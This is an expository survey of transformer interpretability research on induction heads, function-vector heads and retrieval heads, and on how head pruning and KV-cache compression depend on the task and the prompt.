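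$$\mathrm{PM}_h = \frac{1}{3L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{4L}\;\sum_{j<i,\;x_j=x_i} a^h_{i \to j+1}$$

averaged over the 100 sequences. The inner sum runs over earlier copies of the current token and adds up the attention to the token after each copy. A score of 1 means that from the second repetition on, the head attends only to tokens that followed an earlier copy.

For the copying score, they passed random tokens directly through each head and converted its output into a value for every token in the vocabulary. Let $u_j$ be the value for token $j$ of the text so far, $\bar{u}$ the average of these values, and $m$ the token that receives the most attention. The copying score is the average over all positions of

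$$\frac{\max(0,\,u_m-\bar{u})}{\sum_j \max(0,\,u_j-\bar{u})}$$

If a head attends mostly to "fish", and raises "fish" by 3 above the average and "cup" by 1, the result is 0.75.

An induction head needs a high score for both prefix matching and copying. A head that always attends to the previous token and raises its logit can copy, but it cannot continue a repeated sequence. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its logit, much like the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small.

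### The claim about in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting tokens better later in a text, and measured it by comparing the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th. They studied 34 models, including a series of six ranging from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

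In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, and the loss difference rose at the same time from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the actual next token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability. Olsson and colleagues also changed the attention layer so that each key could include part of the previous token's key. With this change, one-layer models could form induction heads, and their loss difference rose too.

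"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports ablations of individual heads only for small models with up to six layers. In small models without feed-forward layers, nearly all of the loss difference came from induction heads. The paper has no such ablations for the series up to 13 billion parameters, so its claim about large models rests mainly on induction heads forming at the same time as in-context learning improves. It acknowledges that other kinds of cooperation between layers may develop in the same period and explain part of the improvement.

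They also examined how some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model behave on meaningful text. One head attended to the word in a translation of the sentence that corresponded to the next word. Another helped label pairs such as "June lion" and "blue pear" by category, and gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. If induction heads can match by meaning as well as by exact token, they could be useful for ordinary tasks like the 14 on which Bansal and colleagues pruned OPT-66B.

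### Induction heads in OPT-66B

Bansal and colleagues found only a small group of heads with high prefix-matching scores in OPT-66B, all from about layer 31 of 64 upwards. Many more heads could copy, most of them in layer 41 or above.

They then added up the prefix-matching scores of all heads and measured how much of this total remained as they removed heads, least important first. An invented model with 100 heads shows how to read the result. Five heads have a prefix-matching score of 0.8, and the other 95 have a score of 0.01. The table gives the share of the total that remains:

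| Heads removed | 20% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads are the most important | 96% | 92% | 86% |
| Importance is unrelated to induction | 80% | 60% | 30% |

In OPT-66B, the important heads and the induction heads seem to overlap only partly. Much of the model's total prefix-matching score remained after the 20% least important heads were pruned, and the score fell steeply only after 40% were pruned. The least important heads therefore do little prefix matching. But if the important heads and the induction heads were the same, the total would hardly fall until pruning reached the most important heads.

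Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone, well after the steep decline in prefix matching had begun. The model could apparently lose a good part of its prefix matching without much harm on these tasks. Some of that loss may not involve induction heads, because the total prefix-matching score includes small scores from thousands of other heads. If all 4,608 heads spread their attention evenly over the text, their scores would add up to about 40, the same total as 40 perfect induction heads.

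The total copying score fell quickly and steadily from the start of pruning, so even unimportant heads can copy. A head's ability to copy therefore poorly predicts whether it survives.

When Bansal and colleagues ranked heads by importance, the surviving heads did more prefix matching if the ranking used prompts with solved examples than if it used prompts without them. This makes sense, since solved examples give an induction head more to match. The least important heads accounted for less of the prefix matching on HellaSwag and ReCoRD than on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

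### What the overlap leaves open

The most important heads of OPT-66B cluster in the middle layers, while the induction heads are in the upper half. The two regions overlap, but many important heads must have some other function. Some may support induction without performing it, like the head that copies information from the previous token. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another example, "context matching" heads, whose outputs reveal which hidden rule generated a sequence. Zeroing them made the induction heads attend to the right tokens less often and reduced the model's accuracy, while zeroing the same number of other heads did much less damage.

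The overlap in OPT-66B is also only a correlation. The prefix-matching score measures a head's attention on random tokens, so an important head could score high and still do something other than induction when the model answers a science question. Bansal and colleagues did not remove the induction heads to see whether accuracy fell.

Attention heads can even show some prefix matching without any training to copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports an experiment that gave an untrained model the output of a trained layer that carries information about previous tokens. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is far below the scores of strong induction heads, which can approach 1, but it means that a low score is weak evidence of what a head learned to do.

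### Removing the induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, mean-ablated induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They chose the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about 10 and 30 heads in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers, so the choice of layers could not explain a larger drop in performance from ablating induction heads.

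Their tasks used arbitrary labels, so the models had to learn from the examples. In the letter task, the model had to answer "Foo" if four letters repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In the word task, "Foo" stood for a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The examples never reused the words of the question, so the model had to match categories. A harder version had four categories and four labels. These are the accuracies with ten examples in the prompt, or 20 for the four-label version:

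| Model and task | Intact | Without 1% induction heads | Without 1% random heads | Without 3% induction heads | Without 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, words | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, words with four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
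| InternLM2-20B, words | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, words with four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Guessing would score 50% with two labels and 25% with four. Removing a selected 3% of heads leaves Llama-3-8B hardly better than guessing on the letter task, while removing a random 3% lowers its score by only 12 points. The larger model usually loses less, but it belongs to a different family, so its size may not be the reason.

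Crosbie and Shutova measured how much adding ten examples to a prompt improved accuracy on seven tests of language understanding. On a test of whether a sentence is subjective, removing induction heads that made up 1% of the heads in Llama-3-8B reduced this improvement by 63.8%, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. On film reviews, removing induction heads reduced the improvement by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. The results were less clear on other tests. On a test of hate speech, for example, removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B did not do considerably more damage than removing random heads.

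They also left the heads in place and only prevented them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. In Llama-3-8B, blocking 1% of the heads in this way reduced accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. In InternLM2-20B, blocking 3% of the heads reduced accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when they were removed, possibly because a blocked head has to attend to other tokens and adds misleading information, while a head removed by mean ablation adds only its usual average.

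This is good evidence that the models used the heads' attention to earlier examples. But Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by prefix matching alone, so their sets may include heads that suppress copying or use the same attention for another purpose.

### Heads that represent the task

Induction cannot explain every case of learning from examples. In the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the answer "slow" does not appear, so there is nothing to copy. The model could instead form an internal representation of the task "give the opposite", called a function vector, and apply it to the new word. Researchers can extract this vector from the outputs of certain heads. When they add it to the model's computation on a prompt without examples, the model often still gives opposites.

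Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with these function-vector heads. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task $t$, which gives $\bar{A}^h_t$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde{p}$ no longer showed the task, and inserted the average output. The head's score is the improvement in the model's prediction $f$ of the correct answer $y$:

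$$S_h = f(\tilde{p} \mid A^h := \bar{A}^h_t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no head in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores are still related. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score. Removing the top induction heads can therefore also remove heads that carry a task representation.

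Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects by removing the strongest induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, then removing the strongest function-vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads. They mean-ablated 1% to 20% of the heads and tested each model on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it much more, and the gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

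The loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used gave the opposite result. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed in larger models. A model may therefore need induction heads to use repetition in a long text but not to learn a task from ten examples. Pruning by importance on few-shot tasks would remove many induction heads, and testing the model on those tasks would not show what it could no longer do.

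Individual heads can also change from induction heads to function-vector heads during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

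*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the function-vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers", which promote the task, and "cancellers", which work against it. Either kind could have a high importance score, because the score depends on the size of a head's effect and not its direction.

### Why the ablation experiments disagree

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the effects attributed to induction heads in earlier experiments came from heads that were also function-vector heads. This may explain part of what Crosbie and Shutova found, since they did not exclude function-vector heads from the heads they removed. But if the overlap in Llama-3-8B is similar to that in the 12 models, the ten or so heads they removed would include at most one or two of the strongest function-vector heads. It is unclear whether so few could account for a loss of 32 points.

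The tasks are probably another reason. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct label always appears several times in the prompt, and a head can find it by matching the question to a similar example. Copying is much less useful when the answer is a word that isn't in the prompt, as with opposites. Their blocking experiment doesn't rule out function-vector heads, because it also prevented heads from attending to the labels in the examples, which a function-vector head might need to identify the task.

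Some important heads of OPT-66B are not induction heads, and their positions do not clearly show that they carry task representations. In Yin and Steinhardt's models, function-vector heads are slightly deeper than induction heads, whereas in OPT-66B the important heads cluster in the middle layers and the induction heads are in the upper half. Yin and Steinhardt did not test any OPT model, so the order may be different there.

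### Induction heads in larger models

Larger models still form induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that the highest induction score rises slightly with model size, while the average of the top 2% falls slightly. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the loss difference was also about the same at every size once induction heads had formed. Olsson and colleagues point out that larger models already predict the 50th token better, so improving by the same amount from there is probably harder and may involve other mechanisms.

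Individual induction heads may nevertheless become easier to remove as models grow, because more heads perform induction. Removing the five strongest had little effect on copying in GPT-2 large, yet *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that induction still depends on a narrow channel between heads. Deleting two dimensions of the residual stream eliminated 82% to 96% of induction ability in six models from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A larger model could therefore depend on induction even if no single induction head gets a high importance score.

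Self-repair also complicates comparisons between model sizes. If smaller models compensate more for lost heads, as *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found for retrieval heads, the damage from removing function-vector heads would appear to grow with size even if all the models relied on them equally. But weaker compensation should also make removing induction heads more harmful in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt found that in larger models, removing induction heads became no more harmful than removing random heads, so self-repair does not easily explain their result.

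How a model's layers are arranged and trained also affects how much it depends on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that uses the same layers repeatedly. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, and the loss difference depended more on induction heads. But when many induction heads were removed, the grown and looped models declined more on both measures than the ordinary one.

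If the trend up to 7 billion parameters continues, the heads that survive pruning on few-shot tasks should look less like induction heads in larger models. Pruning by loss on long texts should keep more induction heads. The OPT-66B results cannot confirm either prediction because Bansal and colleagues measured the induction scores of surviving heads at only one model size. Yin and Steinhardt compared sizes but did not prune the models by importance. Testing the predictions would require pruning several sizes of one model family in the same way, scoring the surviving heads for induction, and then removing the remaining induction heads to see whether the pruned models still depend on them.

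## Retrieval heads and long contexts

Retrieval heads find a fact in the prompt and copy it into the answer. Only about one head in twenty does this in the models tested, but without these heads a model can no longer look things up in a long text. Developers can therefore shrink the KV cache by storing the whole text for the retrieval heads and only a small part of it for the other heads. The other heads stay in the model, so the success of this method does not show that they are redundant.

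### How to find a retrieval head

In the usual test, researchers hide a short fact, the needle, in a long unrelated text, the haystack, and ask a question that only the needle answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to score every head of a model. One of their needles recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if its highest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model generates that same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens for which head $h$ gets credit, its retrieval score is

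$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for nine of the ten tokens in a needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths.

The induction test uses repeated random tokens, so the right token always follows an earlier copy of the current one. In the needle test, the model has to find the beginning of the answer from the question, which usually requires matching by meaning. But once it has written "Dolores", a plain induction head can supply "Park", so some heads may pass both tests. The retrieval score depends only on attention, so a head can score well by attending to "Park" while contributing little to the output.

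### The share of retrieval heads in models of different sizes

Wu and colleagues tested models with 6 to 34 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, as well as Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. Depending on the model, 45% to 73% of the heads never copied a token from the needle. Retrieval heads make up less than 5% of heads according to the abstract, but about 3% to 6% in the detailed results, at the score threshold of 0.1 they used.

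They found that the share of retrieval heads did not change with model size. At 5%, Llama-2-7B would have about 51 retrieval heads out of 1,024 and Llama-2-13B would have 80 out of 1,600, so the number grows with the model. If the share is constant, retrieval heads give no reason to expect the prunable fraction to change with size. But a range of 3% to 6% could include a moderate trend, and only the Llama 2 and Yi families were represented by two sizes.

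The share of retrieval heads also depends on the definition of a retrieval head. Gupta and colleagues counted about a quarter of all heads in the Pythia models as retrieval heads for the name task.

Fine-tuned models mostly reuse the retrieval heads of the model they came from. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further for chat or for longer texts, and Mistral-7B with Mixtral, which its developers presumably built from it. The heads' retrieval scores had a correlation above 0.8 in these pairs, but below 0.1 between model families. Wu and colleagues attribute the low correlation to different training. However, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so even two models with the same training recipe could have their retrieval heads in different places.

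### What happens without them

When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 heads with the highest retrieval scores, every model's score on new needle tests fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. A model that lost only its strongest retrieval heads might still mention the sandwich but leave out the park. As it lost more of them, it invented a fluent answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. The remaining retrieval heads can thus compensate for only part of the loss.

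Intact models sometimes made up answers too, and when they did, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the text instead of the information needed for the answer.

Removing retrieval heads from Mistral-7B-Instruct also hurt its performance on more realistic tasks. On questions about recent news articles, which the model could not answer from memory, its score fell by 9.2% or 23.1%, presumably depending on how many heads Wu and colleagues removed. They also tested the model on MMLU, on grade-school mathematics problems, and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Removing retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered immediately, but significantly lowered its performance when it wrote out its reasoning first. The model lost track of details in the question and reasoned from invented ones. Each step of written reasoning may need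 a number or name from the question or an earlier step, so the model has to look back far more often than when it answers immediately.

### The active heads change from token to token

A retrieval score averaged over 600 tests does not show whether the same heads are active each time. Wu and colleagues found that only 12 heads in a long-text version of Llama-2-7B copied something in every test. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored the heads separately for each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied from the needle at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once.

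The active heads had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.35 with a fixed set, the 20 heads that scored highest overall. Jaccard similarity is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. With 13 active heads, a similarity of 0.35 means eight or nine of them are in the top 20. The similarity between the active sets from one token to the next was only 0.28.

Lin and colleagues also report that the similarity falls to 0.12 when the fixed set contains the top 100 heads. Thirteen active heads can have a similarity of at most 13/100, or 0.13, with a set of that size, so a value of 0.12 means that nearly all of them are in the set. This suggests the opposite of the paper's conclusion that even a broad fixed set misses most active heads. A fixed set of 2% of the heads is too small for this model, but one of 10% includes nearly all the heads active at a typical step.

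Lin and colleagues then removed whichever heads were active at each step and had the model generate the token again. This did far more damage to Llama-3.1-8B than removing an equal number of top-ranked or random heads. Other heads began to copy from the needle, including several from the top 20, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero as the number of removed heads rose to 20. The comparison somewhat favours the active heads, because they were selected for attending to the token the model was about to write. Even so, it shows that a head with a low average score can be necessary for a particular word, and pruning by average scores would remove such heads.

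### Choosing heads by their attention from the question

Copying is a narrow definition of retrieval. A head that finds the relevant paragraph, so that the model can paraphrase it or reason about it, may never attend to the exact word that comes next. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads by how much attention they give to the relevant documents while the model reads the question. For a question $q$ with relevant documents $D^*$, the score is

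$$\mathrm{QR}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\;\sum_{j \in D^*} a^h_{i \to j}$$

where $a^h_{i \to j}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ of the question to token $j$ of the documents, and $|q|$ is the number of tokens in the question. A score of 0.4 means that 40% of the head's attention goes to the relevant documents. The model doesn't have to generate anything, and researchers need to know only which documents are relevant.

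In Llama-3.1-8B, only eight of the top 32 heads by this score were also in the top 32 by copying. Zhang and colleagues found the new top 32 using 70 questions about long chat histories, yet removing them made the model fail almost completely on the needle test. Removing the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, although they were chosen using that test. So the original method had missed heads that matter even for copying.

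The new selection is fairly stable. For Llama-3.1-8B, three separate samples of 128 questions each gave a list of 64 heads, and any two lists shared 51 to 53 heads. Zhang and colleagues chose to use 16 heads in models with up to 8 billion parameters and 32 in Llama-3.1-70B, so these counts do not show how the share of such heads changes with model size.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, provide some evidence that a small fixed set of heads can work for many tasks. They used the same query-focused heads, identified on one set of questions, for a range of other long-text tasks. At each step, they increased every head's attention to the tokens that the query-focused heads attended to. This improved the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by up to 25% in relative terms on two difficult tests with texts of 128,000 tokens.

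They also examined a task in which the model follows a path through a long list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the fixed heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5%, but their attention to it fell sharply. The set of heads stayed the same even though their targets changed at every step. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' result, since some heads may find the right passage while others copy an exact word from it.

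### Giving only some heads the full text

The KV cache grows with every token during generation, but most heads rarely use the entries for distant tokens. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the keys and values of all tokens for some heads. For the rest, called streaming heads, it keeps only those of the first few and most recent tokens. Keeping the first tokens preserves the attention sink, so a usually dormant head can stay dormant.

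They define a retrieval head by what happens when it loses access to the middle of the text. Each head gets a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

$$\alpha\,A_{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{local}}$$

where $A_{\text{full}}$ is its normal output and $A_{\text{local}}$ its output when it can attend only to the first and most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues hid ten random passkeys in a long text and asked the model to repeat them. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the values of $\alpha$, to keep the final residual stream close to normal while making the values as small as possible. Heads whose $\alpha$ remains high get the full text.

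Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, each with its own keys and values. A key and a value have 128 numbers each, and each number takes 2 bytes, so a head needs 512 bytes per token. For a text of 100,000 tokens:

| | Heads | Tokens kept per head | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cache | 1,000 | 100,000 | 51.2 GB |
| Compressed cache, full text | 250 | 100,000 | 12.8 GB |
| Compressed cache, 64 first and 256 recent tokens | 750 | 320 | 0.12 GB |

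The compressed cache takes 12.9 GB, about a quarter of the original. In general, if a share $f$ of the heads keeps all $T$ tokens and the rest keep $w$, the remaining share of the cache is

$$f + (1-f)\,\frac{w}{T}$$

For a text of 1,000 tokens this is 49%, so the method saves much less on short texts. If the model's weights take up another 14 GB, the total memory for the long text falls from 65.2 to 26.9 GB, a factor of 2.4 instead of 4.

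Xiao and colleagues measured reductions in memory of up to 2.55 times for Llama-2-7B, with a quarter of its heads on the full text, and generation was up to 2.18 times as fast. For Llama-3-8B they kept half the heads on the full text, and the reductions were at most 1.67 and 1.50 times. These are the average scores on LongBench, a collection of 21 long-text tasks, for long-text versions of the two models:

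| Model | Heads with full text | Ordinary cache | DuoAttention | First and recent tokens only, same memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 37.5 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 40.1 | 40.2 | 32.3 |

The last column shows that accuracy is much worse when the same amount of memory is spread evenly over all heads, so it matters which heads keep the full text. Xiao and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which fits Llama-3-8B better than Llama-2-7B, which lost 3 points on average and about 9 on summarising conversations.

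### Models with shared keys and values

Llama-3-8B needs a larger share of full caches partly because it uses grouped-query attention. Go and Park (2026) point out in *PeekKV* that deleting a token saves memory only if no query head in the group needs it. If a random 5% of query heads needed the full text, $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%, of groups of four would contain at least one of them, compared with 30% of groups of seven. In *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attribute the limited compression they achieved in a version of Qwen-2.5-7B to its groups of seven.

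Du and colleagues studied models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. They used the same mixture of full and local attention, but trained the values of $\alpha$ by reinforcement learning. The model solved mathematics problems, and the training rewarded settings that led to correct answers and penalised high values of $\alpha$. They then tested two models on reasoning questions with 64,000 tokens of input. Both use groups of four. The table compares their method, RLKV, with DuoAttention:

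| Groups compressed | Llama-3.1-8B-R1, DuoAttention | Llama-3.1-8B-R1, RLKV | Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, DuoAttention | Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, RLKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 49.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| 20% | 49.5 | 50.5 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| 40% | 48.8 | 52.5 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| 60% | 35.3 | 45.3 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

With 400 questions, differences of 2 or 3 points could be chance, but the drop at 80% is too large for that. It means that these models need the full text in far more than 5% of their groups.

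RLKV and DuoAttention also select different heads. In two of three models, compressing RLKV's top heads lowered accuracy much more than compressing DuoAttention's. Compressing RLKV's heads tended to make the models repeat themselves or get the answer wrong, while compressing DuoAttention's mostly made them reason until they ran out of space.

Go and Park instead choose the heads anew for each input. They found that the heads that focus strongly on some part of the prompt while the model reads it often differ from those that do so while it writes. The ranking of heads at the last prompt token had a correlation of 0.58 with their ranking over the whole answer, compared with 0.77 for the ranking at the first generated token. For programs, which often begin with formatting, the correlation reached 0.77 only at the first token with real content. Their method therefore waits for that token, measures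 the most attention each head gives to any single position in the prompt, and divides the cache among the groups accordingly.

Go and Park's method chooses heads for each input, while HeadKV uses a fixed ranking. With Go and Park's method and 10% of the cache, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.9% on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, compared with 80.6% with HeadKV and 93.9% with the full cache. On programming problems, however, Mistral-7B scored higher with HeadKV (35.4%) than with Go and Park's method (31.1%).

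### A head that needs little text may still be necessary

DuoAttention restricts 75% of the heads in Llama-2-7B to a few hundred tokens, but this doesn't show that 75% of the heads can be pruned. Restricting a head changes its contribution to the residual stream by $(A_{\text{local}} - A_{\text{full}})\,W_o$, while removing it changes the contribution by $-A_{\text{full}}\,W_o$, where $A_{\text{local}}$ and $A_{\text{full}}$ are the head's outputs with restricted and full attention and $W_o$ is its output projection. The change from restricting a head can be zero even when the change from removing it is large.

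Take a head that always attends to the previous token. It never uses distant tokens, so restricting it has no effect at all. But induction heads depend on the information it copies, and removing it could disable them. Four cases show how the two tests can differ:

| Head | Restricted to first and recent tokens | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token | No change | Later heads lose information |
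| Dormant on this text | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Retrieves a distant fact | The fact is lost | The fact is lost |
| Retrieves a fact from the last sentence | Little change | The fact may be lost |

Only dormant heads pass both tests, and only while they stay dormant. The first test also depends on how much recent text a head may keep. Du and colleagues compressed 80% of the groups in Llama-3.1-8B-R1 and measured 40.6% accuracy on mathematics problems when the compressed heads kept 80 tokens and 64.6% when they kept 320, compared with 80.8% for the full cache. Some heads evidently need a few hundred tokens but not thousands.

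### Why short tests miss retrieval heads

Short multiple-choice tests may fail to detect the loss of retrieval heads even when the model can no longer search a long text. Many of their questions require knowledge from training, and the model answers with a single letter, so it has little to copy. Wu and colleagues found that removing retrieval heads made little difference on MMLU unless the model wrote out its reasoning. A pruning method that ranks heads by their importance for immediate answers would probably rank many retrieval heads low and remove them early.

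Cache compression gives similarly misleading results on short tests. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B with half the usual cache on MMLU and on MBPP, a set of short programming problems:

| Cache | MMLU | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 79.4% | 47.9% |
| DuoAttention, half the memory | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| First and recent tokens only, half the memory | 77.5% | 5.6% |

When no head can attend to the middle of the text, accuracy on MMLU falls by only 2 points, but the model can hardly write a working program. Programs take many tokens to write, so the problem description may no longer be in the recent text by the time the model finishes. An experimenter who used only MMLU would conclude that almost every head can work without access to the middle of the text.

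## How the task and the prompt change which heads are needed

Which heads a model can lose depends on the test. In OPT-66B, the ranking of heads by importance changes considerably with the task and with the number of solved examples in the prompt. The form of the answer can matter even more. With attention removed from a quarter of its layers, Llama-3.1-8B scores almost the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but loses more than a quarter of its accuracy on math problems that it has to work out in writing.

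### Zero, one and five solved examples

Bansal and colleagues compared their orderings of OPT-66B's heads for different tasks and kinds of prompt using Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_h$ is the difference between the places of head $h$ in the two orderings and $N$ is 4,608. Identical orderings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Averaged over the 14 tasks, the correlation was 0.39 between the zero-shot and one-shot orderings, 0.37 between zero-shot and five-shot, and 0.41 between one-shot and five-shot.

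A correlation of 0.4 means loose agreement. The root-mean-square difference between a head's ranks in the two orderings is about 1,460 places, compared with 1,880 for unrelated orderings. If the scores roughly follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two orderings rank a random pair of heads the same way 64% of the time, and about 48% of the heads in the top 30% of one are also in the top 30% of the other. All the correlations are statistically significant, but with 4,608 heads even a correlation of 0.04 would be.

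Bansal and colleagues conclude that the important heads for one-shot and five-shot prompts overlap more with each other than with those for zero-shot prompts. The evidence for this is weak, since 0.41 is barely higher than 0.39 and the standard deviation across tasks is about 0.03. Some of the disagreement between orderings may also be noise. Measuring that noise would require comparing two orderings computed from different samples of the same kind of prompt.

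### Using one task's ordering for another

The orderings for every pair of tasks also correlate positively. The ordering for ReCoRD, which has long reading passages, correlates least with the others. In the zero-shot setting, its correlation is only 0.13 with both COPA, a test of cause and effect, and WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to.

Bansal and colleagues pruned the model's heads according to their importance for ReCoRD, then tested it on COPA and WinoGrande. Accuracy hardly changed until half the heads were removed, but fell sharply when 70% were removed. Yet they report that the 30% of heads most important for ReCoRD overlap by 71% with the top 30% for COPA and by 76% with the top 30% for WinoGrande.

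The top 30% contains 1,383 heads. Two random sets of this size would share about 415 heads, or 30%, and this number would rarely vary by more than 30. An overlap of 71% is 982 heads, so it cannot be chance. But pruning to ReCoRD's top 30% removes the other 401 of COPA's top heads. The overlap counts every head equally, but the model may need some of those 401 to do COPA. Pruning also removes them all together, so they cannot compensate for one another.

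By the same numbers, a smaller fraction of heads can be pruned when a model has to do several tasks. Together, the top heads for ReCoRD and COPA number 1,784 (2 × 1,383 − 982), which leaves 2,824 heads, or 61%, in neither list. Adding a third task could lower this share but not raise it.

However, the reported overlap is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.13. If the order of heads within the top 30% and within the bottom 70% were unrelated between the tasks, a 71% overlap would give a correlation of 0.37. For the correlation to be only 0.13, the less important heads would have to be partly in reverse order. The percentages may instead describe the bottom 70%, where chance alone gives an overlap of 70% and a correlation of 0.13 would give about 72%. The top 30% would then overlap by only 32% and 44%, which would make the sharp fall in accuracy easy to understand. This is a guess, but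 it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 71% and 76% figures.

The extra damage to COPA and WinoGrande from pruning by ReCoRD's ordering shrank with one example in the prompt and disappeared with five. Bansal and colleagues infer that the tasks come to depend on the same heads. This is plausible because five-shot prompts share a structure across tasks, and heads that process solved examples could be useful for all of them.

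They also tested whether an ordering averaged over the 14 tasks works for new tasks. On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, accuracy was within 1 or 2 points of that with MathQA's own ordering. The averaged ordering did noticeably worse on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply a word instead of choosing from given answers. The learned switches in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* also selected different heads for LAMBADA than for Wikipedia text.

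### Translation from examples

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) studied how models use the prompt when translating between English and French. They tested GPT-Neo 2.7B, BLOOM 3B, and Llama 7B and its chat version. The prompts marked each sentence only with "Q:" and "A:", so the models had to learn from instructions or from five examples that the task was translation.

In one experiment, Sia and colleagues blocked attention to the examples from a certain layer onwards. Starting the block early left the models unable to translate. In the middle layers, starting it one layer later could raise the BLEU score by more than 20 points. From about layer 14 of 32 in Llama, and layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo, blocking the examples made little difference. By then the models had apparently recognised the task and stored it in the residual stream. They still needed attention to the sentence they were translating,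 since blocking that as well harmed translation unless the block started much later.

Sia and colleagues then removed whole attention layers one at a time, using prompts with and without examples. Llama's score dipped when they removed a layer around 15 to 18, even with five examples in the prompt. GPT-Neo largely failed when they removed any one of several layers between 10 and 15. Removing later layers did much less harm. GPT-Neo and BLOOM scored close to zero with instructions alone, so a zero-shot test could not show which of their layers matter.

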